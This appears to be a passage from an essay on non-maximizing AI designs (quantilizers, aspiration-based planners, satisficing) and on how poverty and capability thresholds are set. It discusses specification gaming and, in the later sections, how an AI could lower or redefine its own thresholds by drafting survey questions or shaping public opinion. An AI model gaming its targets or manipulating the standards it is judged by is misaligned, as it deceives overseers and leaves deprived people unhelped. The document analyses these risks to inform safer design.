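A machine that maximizes a capped goal keeps working on the last fraction of a per cent, so a designer who wants it to stop has to change how it chooses. Herbert Simon described the simplest way, satisficing, in the 1950s. In his account, a person has an aspiration level, looks at options one after another and takes the first that reaches it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of someone who stops looking for an apartment once one is good enough.

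Simon proposed his rule to explain how people with limited resources make decisions. Armstrong noticed that it is incomplete as a safety measure because it doesn't determine which of the acceptable plans to choose. Later designs keep the idea of "enough" but try to address this problem.

### Drawing from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which chooses at random from the better part of a base distribution, a set of ordinary plans with probabilities. For a health programme, these might be the plans that experienced officials would write, each weighted by how likely they would be to write it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ and draws one using the officials' weights. If $q$ is 1, it imitates the officials. As $q$ approaches zero, it approaches a maximizer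 that can choose only among plans officials might write.

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, Taylor proved that a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much expected harm as a draw from the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The proof is short. Let $D(a)$ be the base probability of plan $a$ and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Keeping only the top tenth of the plans makes each remaining plan at most ten times as likely as before, so in general $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm done by plan $a$, and harm is never negative, then

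$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The bound holds for any kind of harm, so the designer does not have to anticipate the harm or specify it, as they would with a penalty.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the worst case, in which the best-scoring plans account for all the harm in the base distribution. It suggests choosing $q$ by working backwards from the risk a designer will accept. If the average harm under the base distribution is at most 0.1 units and the designer will accept 2 units, then $q$ can be as low as 0.05.

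The earlier example with 10,000 plans is roughly a 0.1-quantilizer with every plan equally likely, and the chance of picking the gamed plan does rise about tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,001. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses an agent that is even closer to a threshold rule. The agent explores until it has visited every state of its environment, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least a fixed level. Its average loss is close to zero if only a small fraction of the states give false rewards. But visiting every state includes visiting the disastrous ones, which rules the method out for anything like a health system.

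A quantilizer would also work well with a capped goal, because many plans could tie for the top score. Turner and Tadepalli use a version that draws among plans tied at the cut-off in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose 30 per cent of the officials' plans reach the cap and $q$ is 0.1. The machine then draws from the whole 30 per cent, so no plan becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as before, instead of 10 times. This favours ordinary plans once everyone has enough, which thresholds alone do not. Exact ties would be rare, since expected scores of 39.9 and 39.99 differ, so the designer would have to round the scores.

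### Where the quantilizer's bound stops helping

The bound is a multiple of the harm already in the base distribution. If 1 per cent of officials' plans involve falsified records, and those plans score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer will pick only those plans. The base distribution may also contain ordinary injustice. If officials have long overlooked widows' health, as in Sen's example from Bengal, they will overlook it in their plans too, and the quantilizer may favour the plans that neglect it most if its measure relies on complaints.

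*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when a score can underrate plans as well as overrate them. Plans that do unmeasured good can offset the damage done by others, making the base distribution look harmless on average. Carey's version of the guarantee falls by $(1-q)/q$ for each unit of unmeasured good that a plan could do, which is 9 units when $q$ is 0.1. If the score can underrate or overrate a plan without limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee.

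Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward without falling, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of human play, and they did better than the maximizing agents in all three games. But only the hopping robot's quantilizer with $q$ at 0.01 did substantially better than a network trained to imitate all the recordings. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the networks only approximated true quantilizers. So the experiments are stronger evidence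 against maximizing a bad score than they are for using quantilizers.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual steps in a row, and officials take each step one time in 20. They would cause the disaster about once in 64 million attempts. A machine that applied a 0.1-quantilizer separately at each step could take each step half the time, and so cause the disaster once in 64 attempts. A designer can avoid this by having the machine choose a complete plan at the start, but then someone has to supply a base distribution of complete plans covering everything that might happen.

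Caution lowers performance. A quantilizer can only choose plans that have some chance of appearing in its base distribution, so if no official would ever think of a plan that brings everyone above the thresholds, the quantilizer will not find one. It may also have to examine about a million plans to find one in the top millionth.

MIRI suggests that a quantilizer might escape Armstrong's argument that satisficers become maximizers. A satisficer may build a maximizer because that is a good way to reach a fixed level, but a quantilizer draws from ordinary plans and would rarely build one if people rarely do. Demski and Garrabrant reply, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. Both points seem right. The quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer only as long as the base distribution makes that unlikely, and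 an official today might naturally hand part of a plan to optimizing software.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That is fair for the exact version, but best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar bound. A bad plan can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its base probability. Drawing ten plans and keeping the best therefore multiplies expected harm by at most ten. A language model could write the plans, but they would have to be at least as safe as the officials' plans.

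### Several measures and a set of acceptable results

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; slightly corrected version, 2025) describes a planner that has no score to maximize. Jobst Heitzig, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the proposal on human power discussed earlier.

The planner keeps several measures and never combines them into one number. The user gives it an aspiration set, which contains all the expected totals that would be acceptable. One of the paper's examples is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. With $o$ oranges, $a$ apples and a cost of $c$ euros, the set is

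$$\{(o, a, c) : o, a \ge 0,\ \ c \le o + a = 10\}$$

Buying three oranges and seven apples for nine euros is acceptable, and so is buying ten apples for ten euros. Neither purchase ranks above the other in the set.

For capabilities, the set could be a box, with a range for each capability that starts at its threshold. Each total must then fall within its own range, which fits Nussbaum's view of the capabilities better than any single score does. The set has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. A box is convex, but the set allowed by the rule "at least nine thresholds out of ten" isn't. If one acceptable result is slightly short on health alone and another is slightly short on education alone, their average may be short on both.

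Before acting, the planner needs a model of its environment that lists every situation, the actions available in it and the probability of each consequence. It works backwards from the end to find which expected totals it can still reach from each situation. The set of these totals can have a complicated shape, so the planner approximates it with a simpler shape that fits inside. With $d$ measures, it takes $d+1$ reference policies and considers all mixtures of their results, which form a line segment for one measure and a triangle for two.

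Each time it acts, the planner has to keep the average within the acceptable set. Suppose health is the only measure and the acceptable range is 9 to 11. The planner first picks a candidate action freely, perhaps because it's the least disruptive. If that action can lead only to totals between 0 and 6, the planner shifts the range down until it fits, to 4 to 6. It then looks for a second action that leads to higher totals. If it finds one with totals between 12 and 20, it shifts the original range up to 12 to 14. Taking the first action with probability 3/8 and the second with probability 5/8 brings the average range back to 9 to 11. With more measures, the planner uses more counteracting actions, and it always makes the freely chosen action as likely as it can.

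The planner must also allow for chance after it acts. Suppose it has chosen an action with an acceptable range of 9 to 11. The action is equally likely to lead to a good situation, with possible totals of 8 to 16, or a bad one, with possible totals of 0 to 8. These average to a possible range of 4 to 12, and the middle of the acceptable range, 10, is three quarters of the way up. The planner therefore aims three quarters of the way up the possible range in either situation, at 14 in the good one and 6 in the bad one. The new acceptable ranges are 13 to 15 and 5 to 7, which still average 9 to 11. If a new range extends beyond what is possible in its situation, the planner shrinks it to fit.

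Every step keeps the average inside the previous set and keeps the new sets reachable, so the expected totals end up in the set the user specified. Dima and colleagues prove this for any aspiration set that overlaps what the reference policies can reach, and they prove that suitable reference policies exist whenever the aspiration is achievable. The guarantee is exact if the model is right, and the planner can meet it without maximizing the measures.

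### Computing cost and spare freedom

Preparing the plan takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, where a transition is a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The time needed for each later decision grows in proportion to the number of actions and, for the simplest aspiration sets, with at most the fourth power of the number of measures. It does not depend on the number of situations.

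The paper's cost formula also depends on the number of corners, and a box has many more than those simplest sets. For ten measures, the simplest shape has 11 corners and a box has 1,024. A box for 30 measures has more than a billion. A designer could replace the box with a simpler shape inside it that keeps every minimum but limits the combined surplus above them. This would exclude some acceptable results without lowering anybody's threshold.

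Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies. They ran 1,000 random simulations for each number of measures from one to eight, and the average number of attempts was always below $2d+1$. This is encouraging, but the environments lasted only ten steps, with two actions available at each, and the planner has not been tested on anything as complicated as a town or a country.

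Many actions are usually compatible with the aspiration set, so the planner can choose among them based on safety. One criterion is how far the planner departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. Another, which the paper calls disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. For example, a state from which the agent could bring about any of 1,024 futures has a potential of 10 bits, while a state with only two possible futures has 1 bit. Preferring states with low potential would discourage the agent from acquiring power it does not need.

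Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimizing any of these criteria, because optimization itself can have unintended consequences. They would make safer actions more likely but keep some randomness, reasoning that a random adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This approach answers the complaint that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined once it has enough. It does not guarantee safety, because a criterion only affects the choice among actions that fulfil the aspiration, and all of those might be bad.

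### Averages, gambles and guarantees

A limit on expected totals is not yet a capability threshold, because it doesn't guarantee each person the minimum. If the measure is a population's average health and the minimum is 10, the planner can meet it by giving half the people 20 and the other half 0. Giving each person a separate measure prevents one person's 20 from making up for another's 0. But the planner could still meet every minimum by giving each person an even chance of 20 or 0, since the expected value is 10. SITAlign's constraints allow the same kind of gamble.

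The planner's method can produce a milder version of the same thing. In the example with two situations, the planner aimed for 14 in the good one and 6 in the bad one. If the person's health threshold is 10, aiming for 12 and 8 would have been better, because the average would be the same but the shortfall in the bad situation would be 2 instead of 4.

One remedy is to cap each person's level before taking the average, as a capped goal does. The even gamble then counts as 5. The designer has to set the minimum slightly below 10, because an average capped level of exactly 10 would require certainty of reaching 10. A minimum of 9.5 excludes the gamble but still allows a 5 per cent chance of 0.

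Another remedy is to require a minimum probability for each person. Dima and colleagues show that the planner can handle this. Each measure equals 1 if a particular event has happened by the end and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of the event. If there are $k$ desirable events that should each have a probability of at least $\alpha$, the aspiration set is

$$[\alpha, 1]^k$$

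With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the even gamble fails because it reaches the threshold only half the time. This kind of constraint is much closer to what Nussbaum means by guaranteeing a capability to every citizen, but it is demanding.

The first drawback is that the machine has to track more information than it would need to plan for an expected total. To plan for the probability that a person reaches 10, it has to remember how much that person has already received, because somebody with 9 needs only a little more. So it has to treat every combination of people's levels as a separate situation. Even if it recorded only whether each person was above or below one threshold, 30 people would give more than a billion combinations, and the planner's preparation time grows with the number of transitions between them.

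A minimum probability, like a simple count of thresholds reached, doesn't count partial progress, so the machine has no reason to help anyone it can't bring up to the threshold. A designer could add a second constraint, such as allowing nobody more than a one in 1,000 chance of falling below 5, but each added constraint makes planning harder.

The guarantee also does not determine how failures are spread. If each of a million people has a 99 per cent chance of adequate food, the failures might be independent, leaving about 10,000 people hungry. Or there might be a 1 per cent chance of a famine that leaves all million hungry. Each person's chance is the same in both cases, but most governments would prepare for them very differently.

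Finally, a rule with a fixed permitted chance of failure can score nearly identical options very differently. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) constructs a problem where every action has some chance of returning nothing and otherwise returns a high reward. One action's chance of failure is slightly below the permitted level and the others' are slightly above it. A criterion based on that level scores the first action at the full reward and the others at zero. If the permitted chance of failure is 1 per cent, a health plan that fails 0.9 per cent of people would pass and one that fails 1.1 per cent would not. Each plan would need about 20,000 people for the observed difference to reach twice its standard error.

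*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) instead fixes the probability and maximizes the level that the agent can reach with it, by solving a series of ordinary planning problems with target levels. A machine using this rule wouldn't ignore people who can't reach 10, since it would still raise the level that they are nearly certain to get. But it would also keep raising that level past 10 for others, so the designer would have to cap it again.

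### When the level is out of reach

A decision rule that stops at enough must also cover cases where enough cannot be assured. Shinriki and colleagues cite foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need, and reliable sources when they expect to get enough. A machine required to reach a threshold with some minimum probability might act similarly. Suppose it can give a person either a guaranteed level of 9, or a 20 per cent chance of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of 0. If the threshold is 10, only the gamble can reach it. That gamble makes sense for an animal that will starve tonight without more food, but it is a terrible choice for a person who could live tolerably at 9.

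Shinriki and colleagues study a learning rule called Risk-sensitive Satisficing. An agent repeatedly chooses among options that each pay off with an unknown probability, and it has a satisfaction level $S$. It values option $i$ as

$$I_i = \rho_i(\bar{r}_i - S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past trials spent on that option and $\bar{r}_i$ is its average reward so far. The agent always takes the option with the highest value.

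Suppose an agent has spent 80 per cent of its trials on an option that paid off 60 per cent of the time, and the rest on one that paid off 40 per cent of the time. If $S$ is 0.5, the options' values are 0.08 and −0.02, and the agent stays with the better option. If $S$ is 1, both options fall short and the values become −0.32 and −0.12, so the agent switches to the worse one. It will keep switching between them, and in the long run it tends to spend about 60 per cent of its trials on the better option.

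The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with eight options each. The rule performed well when they set the level between the two best options, so that only the best was good enough. When they set it at 1, which no option could be expected to reach, the search never settled, and the losses compared with always choosing the best option grew steadily. A version that lowered its level as evidence came in lost less than both the fixed version and SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup>, a competing method that chooses among satisfactory options if there are any and otherwise explores as an ordinary maximizing method would.

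These are small simulations with fixed probabilities, and the researchers have not proved that their way of lowering the level is the best. Even so, the problem would probably be worse with capability thresholds, because in most countries many people are below at least one of them. Endless search would mean trying one health policy after another on the same population, including policies already known to be worse. Under SAT-UCB<sup>+</sup>, the machine would behave like a maximizer where people are furthest from having enough.

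Letting the machine lower its own target would make it easier for the search to end, but it would also let the machine decide what people should settle for. A designer could instead keep the target separate from the threshold. For example, the machine could have a temporary target of 8 while the threshold stays at 10, and anyone below 10 would still count as having a shortfall. People would then have to decide when to raise the target again.

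### A trusted starting point and a reason to hold back

All these rules need more than a threshold can provide. A quantilizer, for example, needs a base distribution whose average harm is known to be small. Demski and Garrabrant ask where such a distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its error. Records of what officials did in the past help with familiar problems but give little information about rare disasters, which could account for most of the expected harm.

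Dima and colleagues' planner needs an accurate model of the world instead. In the example with two situations, it aimed for 14 in the good one and 6 in the bad one because they were equally likely in its model. If the bad situation happens 80 per cent of the time, the expected total is 7.6, below the acceptable range of 9 to 11, and the planner could not detect the error before acting.

Developers also need a reason to accept less than the best score. Demski and Garrabrant compare the quantilizer's setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Marklund and colleagues' "Goldilocks" result implies that some moderate setting is better than none, but does not show where it is. A company that turns the knob a little further than its competitors will have better results to show customers, and those results will not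 show the extra risk.

A target with thresholds makes restraint easier to justify once people have enough, because a higher score would then be worth nothing to whoever commissioned the system. While people are still below the thresholds, caution leaves some of them without help. A health ministry that moves from a 0.1-quantilizer to a 0.01-quantilizer might reach thousands more patients this year, a benefit that is easy to count. The move would also raise the limit on expected harm tenfold, though the harm may never happen.

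## Where the thresholds sit and who sets them

Every formula and decision rule so far has included a number for the threshold, which the examples set at 10 to keep the arithmetic easy. Someone building a real system would have to defend the number they chose. Critics of sufficientarianism, the view that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough, doubt that anyone can defend a particular threshold.

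### Why one small step should count for so much

Opportunities come in degrees. Many small improvements separate someone who can read a bus timetable from someone who can read a contract, and nothing about literacy marks one of those improvements as the point where a person can read well enough. The philosopher Richard Arneson concludes that any threshold on such a scale is arbitrary. He also objects to giving strict priority to getting people over the threshold, because a tiny gain that carries one person over it would then outweigh a huge gain that leaves another just short.

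In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separates two claims that sufficientarians make: the positive claim that bringing people up to the threshold is especially important, and the negative claim that inequalities above it don't matter to justice. If the threshold is low, the negative claim is hard to accept, because someone who has barely escaped hunger would be owed nothing more. A high threshold makes the positive claim hard to justify, because it is unclear why a person just below a very comfortable level should have special priority over a person just above it.

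How much of this applies to a machine depends on its formula. The table shows how much the machine's score improves under three of the goals discussed earlier when the threshold is 10 and one person gains one unit.

| Gain | Thresholds reached | Total shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| From 9 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From 10 to 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Arneson's objection applies in full to a machine that counts thresholds reached. If the machine instead minimizes total shortfall, the step that reaches the line is worth the same as any step below it, though the next step is worth nothing. Squaring each shortfall removes that break too, because gains count for less as the person gets closer to the line. With the line at 10, a gain from 9.9 to 10 improves the squared score by only 0.01. A designer can therefore avoid the sudden jump by choosing the right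 formula, but the formula doesn't show why the line should be at 10. Moving it to 12 would give a new claim to everyone between 10 and 12.

### Dignity and duress

Nussbaum bases the thresholds on human dignity but leaves each nation to set the exact levels. In *Creating Capabilities* she advises nations to aim high enough to demand effort without being utopian. We can use dignity to judge clear cases, such as a child who goes hungry, but not to decide whether nine years of schooling is enough or ten. An AI would have to take its numbers from each country's laws and court decisions. Ten capabilities in 100 countries would require at least 1,000 numbers, and few countries are likely to have defined how much opportunity for play is adequate.

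Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, define the line more precisely. They take the word "duress" from criminal law, where heavy pressure can reduce a person's blame for a crime. In their sense, a person is under duress if she faces pressure in a central area of life that would impede any normal human being's ability to succeed there. She has enough once she is free of such pressure in every central area. This line is well above basic needs, which they regard as what people require to survive rather than to succeed.

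This is a better reply to Arneson than dignity alone, because it explains what changes at the threshold. Crossing it removes a serious obstacle and gives a person a fair chance of a successful life, even if she still has less than others. But pressure also comes in degrees, and Axelsen and Nielsen require "sufficient probabilities" of success without naming a probability. If an AI put a girl's chance of a decent education at 60 per cent, it would still be unclear whether that was enough. Their examples only narrow the range. An average lifespan of 55 years is clearly too short, and a decent apartment is clearly adequate housing even if other people own mansions.

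The word "normal" is also a problem. If custom has kept nearly every woman in a district out of school, a machine that learned from local records what a normal woman achieves might classify none of them as being under unusual pressure.

Axelsen and Nielsen hold that each capability has its own threshold, and that some thresholds depend on what other people have. They imagine a society that gives aristocrats two votes each and everyone else one. The commoners' single vote is worth less than it would be if everyone had one, and the law also marks them as lesser citizens. Having enough of capabilities like political influence and social standing therefore requires something close to equality, while a decent absolute level is enough for health or housing.

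A machine could represent a relative threshold as a fraction of others' average level. Suppose the fraction is 0.9, most people have political influence of 10, and a minority has 6, so the minority's threshold is 9. The machine can close the gap by raising the minority to 9 or by cutting everyone else to about 6.7. Reducing others' influence is the right remedy in the original example, where it means taking away the aristocrats' second vote, but a machine could also meet the target by silencing people who use their influence well. A relative threshold also needs an absolute minimum, because otherwise a society where nobody has any influence would satisfy it.

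### More lines, or a blurred one

Yitzhak Benbaji, another defender of sufficiency, proposes three thresholds on one scale, marking personhood, pain and luxury. People below the lowest have the strongest claims. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises Axelsen and Nielsen's account in a related way. It separates capabilities tied to basic needs from those tied to life in society and gives each group its own set of thresholds, with some priority between the two sets. *Rescuing sufficientarianism from itself* also defends several levels, measured in capabilities, and lists arbitrariness among the main criticisms of the sufficiency view.

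With more thresholds, the exact position of each one matters less. Suppose a designer sets thresholds at 4, 10 and 16 and adds up a person's shortfalls from all three. A unit of improvement then counts three times below 4, twice between 4 and 10, once between 10 and 16, and not at all above 16. If the middle threshold should have been at 11, the unit between 10 and 11 counts once when it should count twice. With a single threshold at 10, that unit would not have counted at all. However, ten capabilities now need 30 numbers, three for each, and the designer has to justify all of them.

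A vague threshold goes further. Most people would agree that a level of 7 is too little and a level of 13 is enough, and disagree about the levels between. A designer could respect that by counting a person as fully deprived at or below a level $l$, not deprived at or above $h$, and partly deprived between the two:

$$g(x) = \frac{h - x}{h - l} \quad \text{for } l < x < h$$

With $l = 8$ and $h = 12$, a rise from 9.9 to 10.1 lowers the person's deprivation from 0.525 to 0.475 instead of from 1 to 0. Used alone, this measure gives a machine no reason to raise anyone from 2 to 7, because both levels count as full deprivation. Averaging the ordinary shortfall over all the lines between 8 and 12 avoids this problem.

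Disagreement about where a threshold sits can be used to set the weights. Axelsen and Nielsen mention Sen's suggestion of weighting capabilities, and would weight each one by how certain people are that it is central. A designer could weight threshold levels in a similar way. If 70 per cent of a citizens' panel think the minimum is ten years of school and 30 per cent think it is twelve, each missing year up to the tenth counts fully, and the eleventh and twelfth count 0.3 each. This gives a machine a usable number, but the number is based on the panel's beliefs about what is enough, which can be wrong or change.

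### The Multidimensional Poverty Index

The best-known thresholds in use are those of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with a research centre at the University of Oxford. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, and classes 1.2 billion of them, or 18.9 per cent, as poor.

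The index uses thresholds at two stages. First, each of ten indicators has its own cutoff. A household is deprived in schooling, for instance, if nobody old enough has completed six years, and in drinking water if improved water is at least a 30-minute round trip on foot. UNDP then adds up the household's deprivations, weighting the two health and two education indicators at 1/6 each and the six standard-of-living indicators at 1/18 each. UNDP (2025) classes everyone in a household as poor if the total is at least one third, severely poor if it is at least one half, and vulnerable if it is at least one fifth but less than one third.

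These rules show how arbitrary a threshold can look. A household deprived in all six standard-of-living indicators and nothing else scores 6/18, or exactly one third, so its members count as poor. If it gets electricity, its score falls to 5/18 and they count as vulnerable instead, although they still cook with dung and lack a proper toilet. A household that starts at 8/18 would still count as poor after getting electricity.

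The index value, which multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average deprivation among them, falls when a poor household becomes less deprived but remains poor. It falls much more when a household crosses the poverty line. Moving a household from 8/18 to 7/18 removes 1/18 from the total behind the index. Moving one from 6/18 to 5/18 removes the whole 6/18, because UNDP stops counting its deprivations. A machine that minimized the index value would therefore gain six times as much by connecting the less deprived household.

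Moving the cutoff greatly changes how many people count as poor. Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* (2026) reports that nearly 952 million people are classed as vulnerable. Lowering the cutoff from one third to one fifth would count them as poor too, raising the total to about 2.1 billion, or roughly a third of the population covered. For Afghanistan, the article also gives the figure for severe poverty, which shows the effect of raising the cutoff.

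| Cutoff | Share of Afghans classed as poor |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 84.8 per cent |
| One third | 64.9 per cent |
| One half | 39.1 per cent |

But very small changes to the cutoff may not affect who is counted. When all ten indicators are available, every score is a multiple of 1/18, so any cutoff above 5/18 and up to 6/18 selects the same people.

The indicators also fit Nussbaum's list only loosely. They cover health, education and material living standards but omit political voice, affiliation and play, and they apply to households, whereas she insists on assessing individuals. If one man has six years of schooling, his household doesn't count as deprived on the schooling indicator, even if his wife and sisters never went to school. An AI aiming at this threshold could meet it by educating one person per household, and would probably choose whoever was easiest to educate.

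A change in the count also doesn't always reflect a newly observed change in people's lives. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports a like-for-like rise of 51.5 million in the number of poor people since the previous update, but 15.8 million of that rise comes from updated population estimates in 95 countries that had no new survey data. Only 13 countries had newly updated poverty estimates. In two of them, Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell while the number rose, so whether an AI had succeeded there would depend on which figure its designers had chosen.

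### Grootboom and the reasonable policy

Courts can enforce a minimum without putting a number on it. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve that right over time. In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), the Constitutional Court heard a claim from Irene Grootboom and several hundred other people who had lost their shacks in an eviction near Cape Town.

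Lawyers urged the court to define a minimum core, a basic level of housing that the state owes everyone immediately. The idea came from a United Nations committee on social and economic rights. The court declined, partly because it did not have enough information and people's needs differ. Some need land, some need a house as well, and others need money to build one. The judges instead asked whether the government's housing policy was reasonable, and found that it wasn't, because it made no provision for people in desperate need.

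The court set no threshold, so its standard avoids the charge of arbitrariness. The standard also applies to the policy itself, whereas most threshold formulas cover only where people end up. A policy can be reasonable even if many people still lack adequate houses, so the standard doesn't require endless effort, and its reference to available resources limits what the state has to spend.

The standard would be hard to use as a machine's goal because "reasonable" gives it no number to calculate. Training a second model to predict what judges would accept would create another proxy, and the machine might then learn to write plans that sound considerate of the desperate. The court's approach works better as a test that people apply to plans they can reject. Even then, a court that lacked the information to define a minimum level of housing would probably struggle to assess a machine's plan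 for a whole economy.

### Too low and too high

A threshold that is too low permits deprivation. A machine that treated the poverty index's schooling cutoff as its target would have no reason to help a girl continue past her sixth year of school. A low threshold also leaves more of what people have unprotected from a machine that will trade any surplus for a little more certainty. If someone has 14 units of a capability, a threshold of 10 leaves 4 unprotected, and a threshold of 6 leaves 8.

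If the threshold is too high, the machine never meets it, and the world is far from meeting even modest thresholds. The poverty index uses cutoffs for acute poverty, yet 51.4 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa count as poor by them. Only 33 of the 89 countries with trend data have halved their index value in less than 15 years. Powerful AI might speed up this progress, but a machine aiming at Nussbaum's much more demanding list would probably start with most of humanity below at least one threshold. The target would then be unbounded in practice, and neither a maximizer nor a satisficer would have a reason to stop searching.

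A threshold set too low is easier to correct than one set too high. If a machine stops too early, people can see who is still badly off and raise the threshold, although a child who has missed school can't get those years back. If the target is unattainable, people may mistake the machine's constant activity for diligence until one of its plans does serious harm. This favours giving the machine a modest target at first, provided that people keep a higher threshold for judging whether society is just and go on helping those who fall between the two.

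### When the machine can move the line

If a capable AI sets the thresholds it has to meet, it has a reason to choose easy ones, even if it can read every nutrition study and every court judgment. An AI built to minimize total shortfall could reduce the shortfall to zero by setting each threshold at the level of the worst-off person. In Afghanistan, raising the index's cutoff from one third to one half would cut measured poverty by nearly 26 percentage points without improving anyone's life.

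Lowering the threshold is also an unusually efficient way for an AI to cheat, because it reduces the measured shortfall of everyone below it at once. If 50 million people are below a threshold, lowering it by a tenth of a unit removes up to 5 million units of measured shortfall. Helping those people by the same amount would mean reaching each of them. The AI could effectively move the threshold without formal authority over it, by drafting the survey questions, deciding what counts as improved sanitation, or advising the officials who make the decision.

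The alternative is public deliberation, which both Nussbaum and Sen would want. Axelsen and Nielsen add that the central areas of life are not simply whatever the majority prefers, and that any list should stay open to criticism. But the outcome of deliberation depends on what people think is enough, which depends partly on what they are used to. Adaptive preferences can therefore shape the thresholds, even though the capability list was supposed to keep them out of the target.

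A small model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose people live at a level $x$ of 6, the threshold starts at 10, and each year the public moves the threshold a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards what it is used to:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t - \lambda(\tau_t - x)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shortfall drops from 4 to about 1.9 in seven years, even if people's lives stay the same and no one manipulates them. But an AI that writes much of what people read could raise $\lambda$, perhaps by praising modest lives or by describing the current level as normal. If $\lambda$ rose to 0.2, the shortfall would halve in just over three years.

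Thresholds can also drift upwards. As countries get richer, people reasonably come to expect more schooling. But a company that sells an AI's services would benefit if people always felt they had slightly less than enough, and if a threshold rose as fast as people's lives improved, the AI would never reach it and stop. Telling these cases apart requires a view about which influences on a threshold are legitimate, which is the same problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found unsolved for preferences.

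Ruan deliberately gives no formula for valuing human flourishing, although the theory treats some thresholds as levels below which gains elsewhere can't make up for the shortfall. Ruan asks people to make the thresholds and a legitimate decision procedure explicit first, so that the mathematics is based on those moral choices and doesn't hide them. That would make it harder for a machine to hide a convenient threshold in technical detail, but it would help little if the public openly chose a low threshold after years of the machine's influence.

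### Fixed floors, independent setters and ranges

One remedy is to keep the thresholds fixed for years between revisions. If the public in the model above revised the line once a decade instead of once a year, still moving it a tenth of the way each time, the shortfall would take about 66 years to halve. People would probably make bigger changes after waiting ten years, so it would halve sooner than that. The poverty index is a mild example. It began in 2010, and according to UNDP its estimates since 2018 have used a revised method. Keeping the same method for years also makes it easier to tell whether a change in the figures comes from people's lives or from the definitions.

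Slow revision is a particular problem for AI because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about updating goals depends on people correcting the machine often enough to stop it before it ruins something the goal omits. A frozen list would protect the thresholds from capture but leave its omissions in place. A reasonable compromise would be to let people add protections quickly but require several votes, years apart, to lower a threshold. Too many quick additions could still make the target unattainable. A machine could also change what a threshold means without changing the number. For example, it could keep the 30-minute limit for water but change how surveyors time the walk.

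A court, a statistical office or a citizens' assembly could set the thresholds without answering to whoever runs the AI. Outsiders can check their work if the methods are public. UNDP publishes the programs behind the poverty index, and much of the household survey data is online, so researchers can reproduce the results. If someone moved a cutoff to make the figures look better, others could recalculate them with the old one.

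But legal independence doesn't guarantee independent information. A judge with a secure salary may still rely on summaries, forecasts and survey analyses that the machine produced. It would help to have separate panels work from raw data, some without access to the machine's advice, and to compare their answers. The panel members would still live in a society that the machine has been shaping.

Ranges reduce the need to agree on an exact number, as the three policies compared earlier show. P gave the two people levels of (12, 12) and (9, 9), Q gave (10, 10) and (10, 8), and R gave (40, 40) and (8, 8). The table shows the total shortfall if the threshold for both capabilities is from 8 to 12.

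| Threshold | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

P is at least as good as the others at every level, so people who disagree about the threshold can still agree on P, and the machine gains nothing by moving the threshold within the range. This depends on the formula. If the machine counted thresholds reached, P would rank first with the threshold at 9, but Q would rank first with it at 10.

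Ranges also don't settle every choice. If P were unavailable, Q would be better than R with the line at 9 or 10, but R would be better at 12. The machine should then refer the choice to people, because letting it pick a point in the range would give it back the power to choose a convenient threshold. A wide range would leave many decisions to people, and narrowing it would again require agreement on fairly exact numbers.

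## Conflicts among capabilities and people below the thresholds

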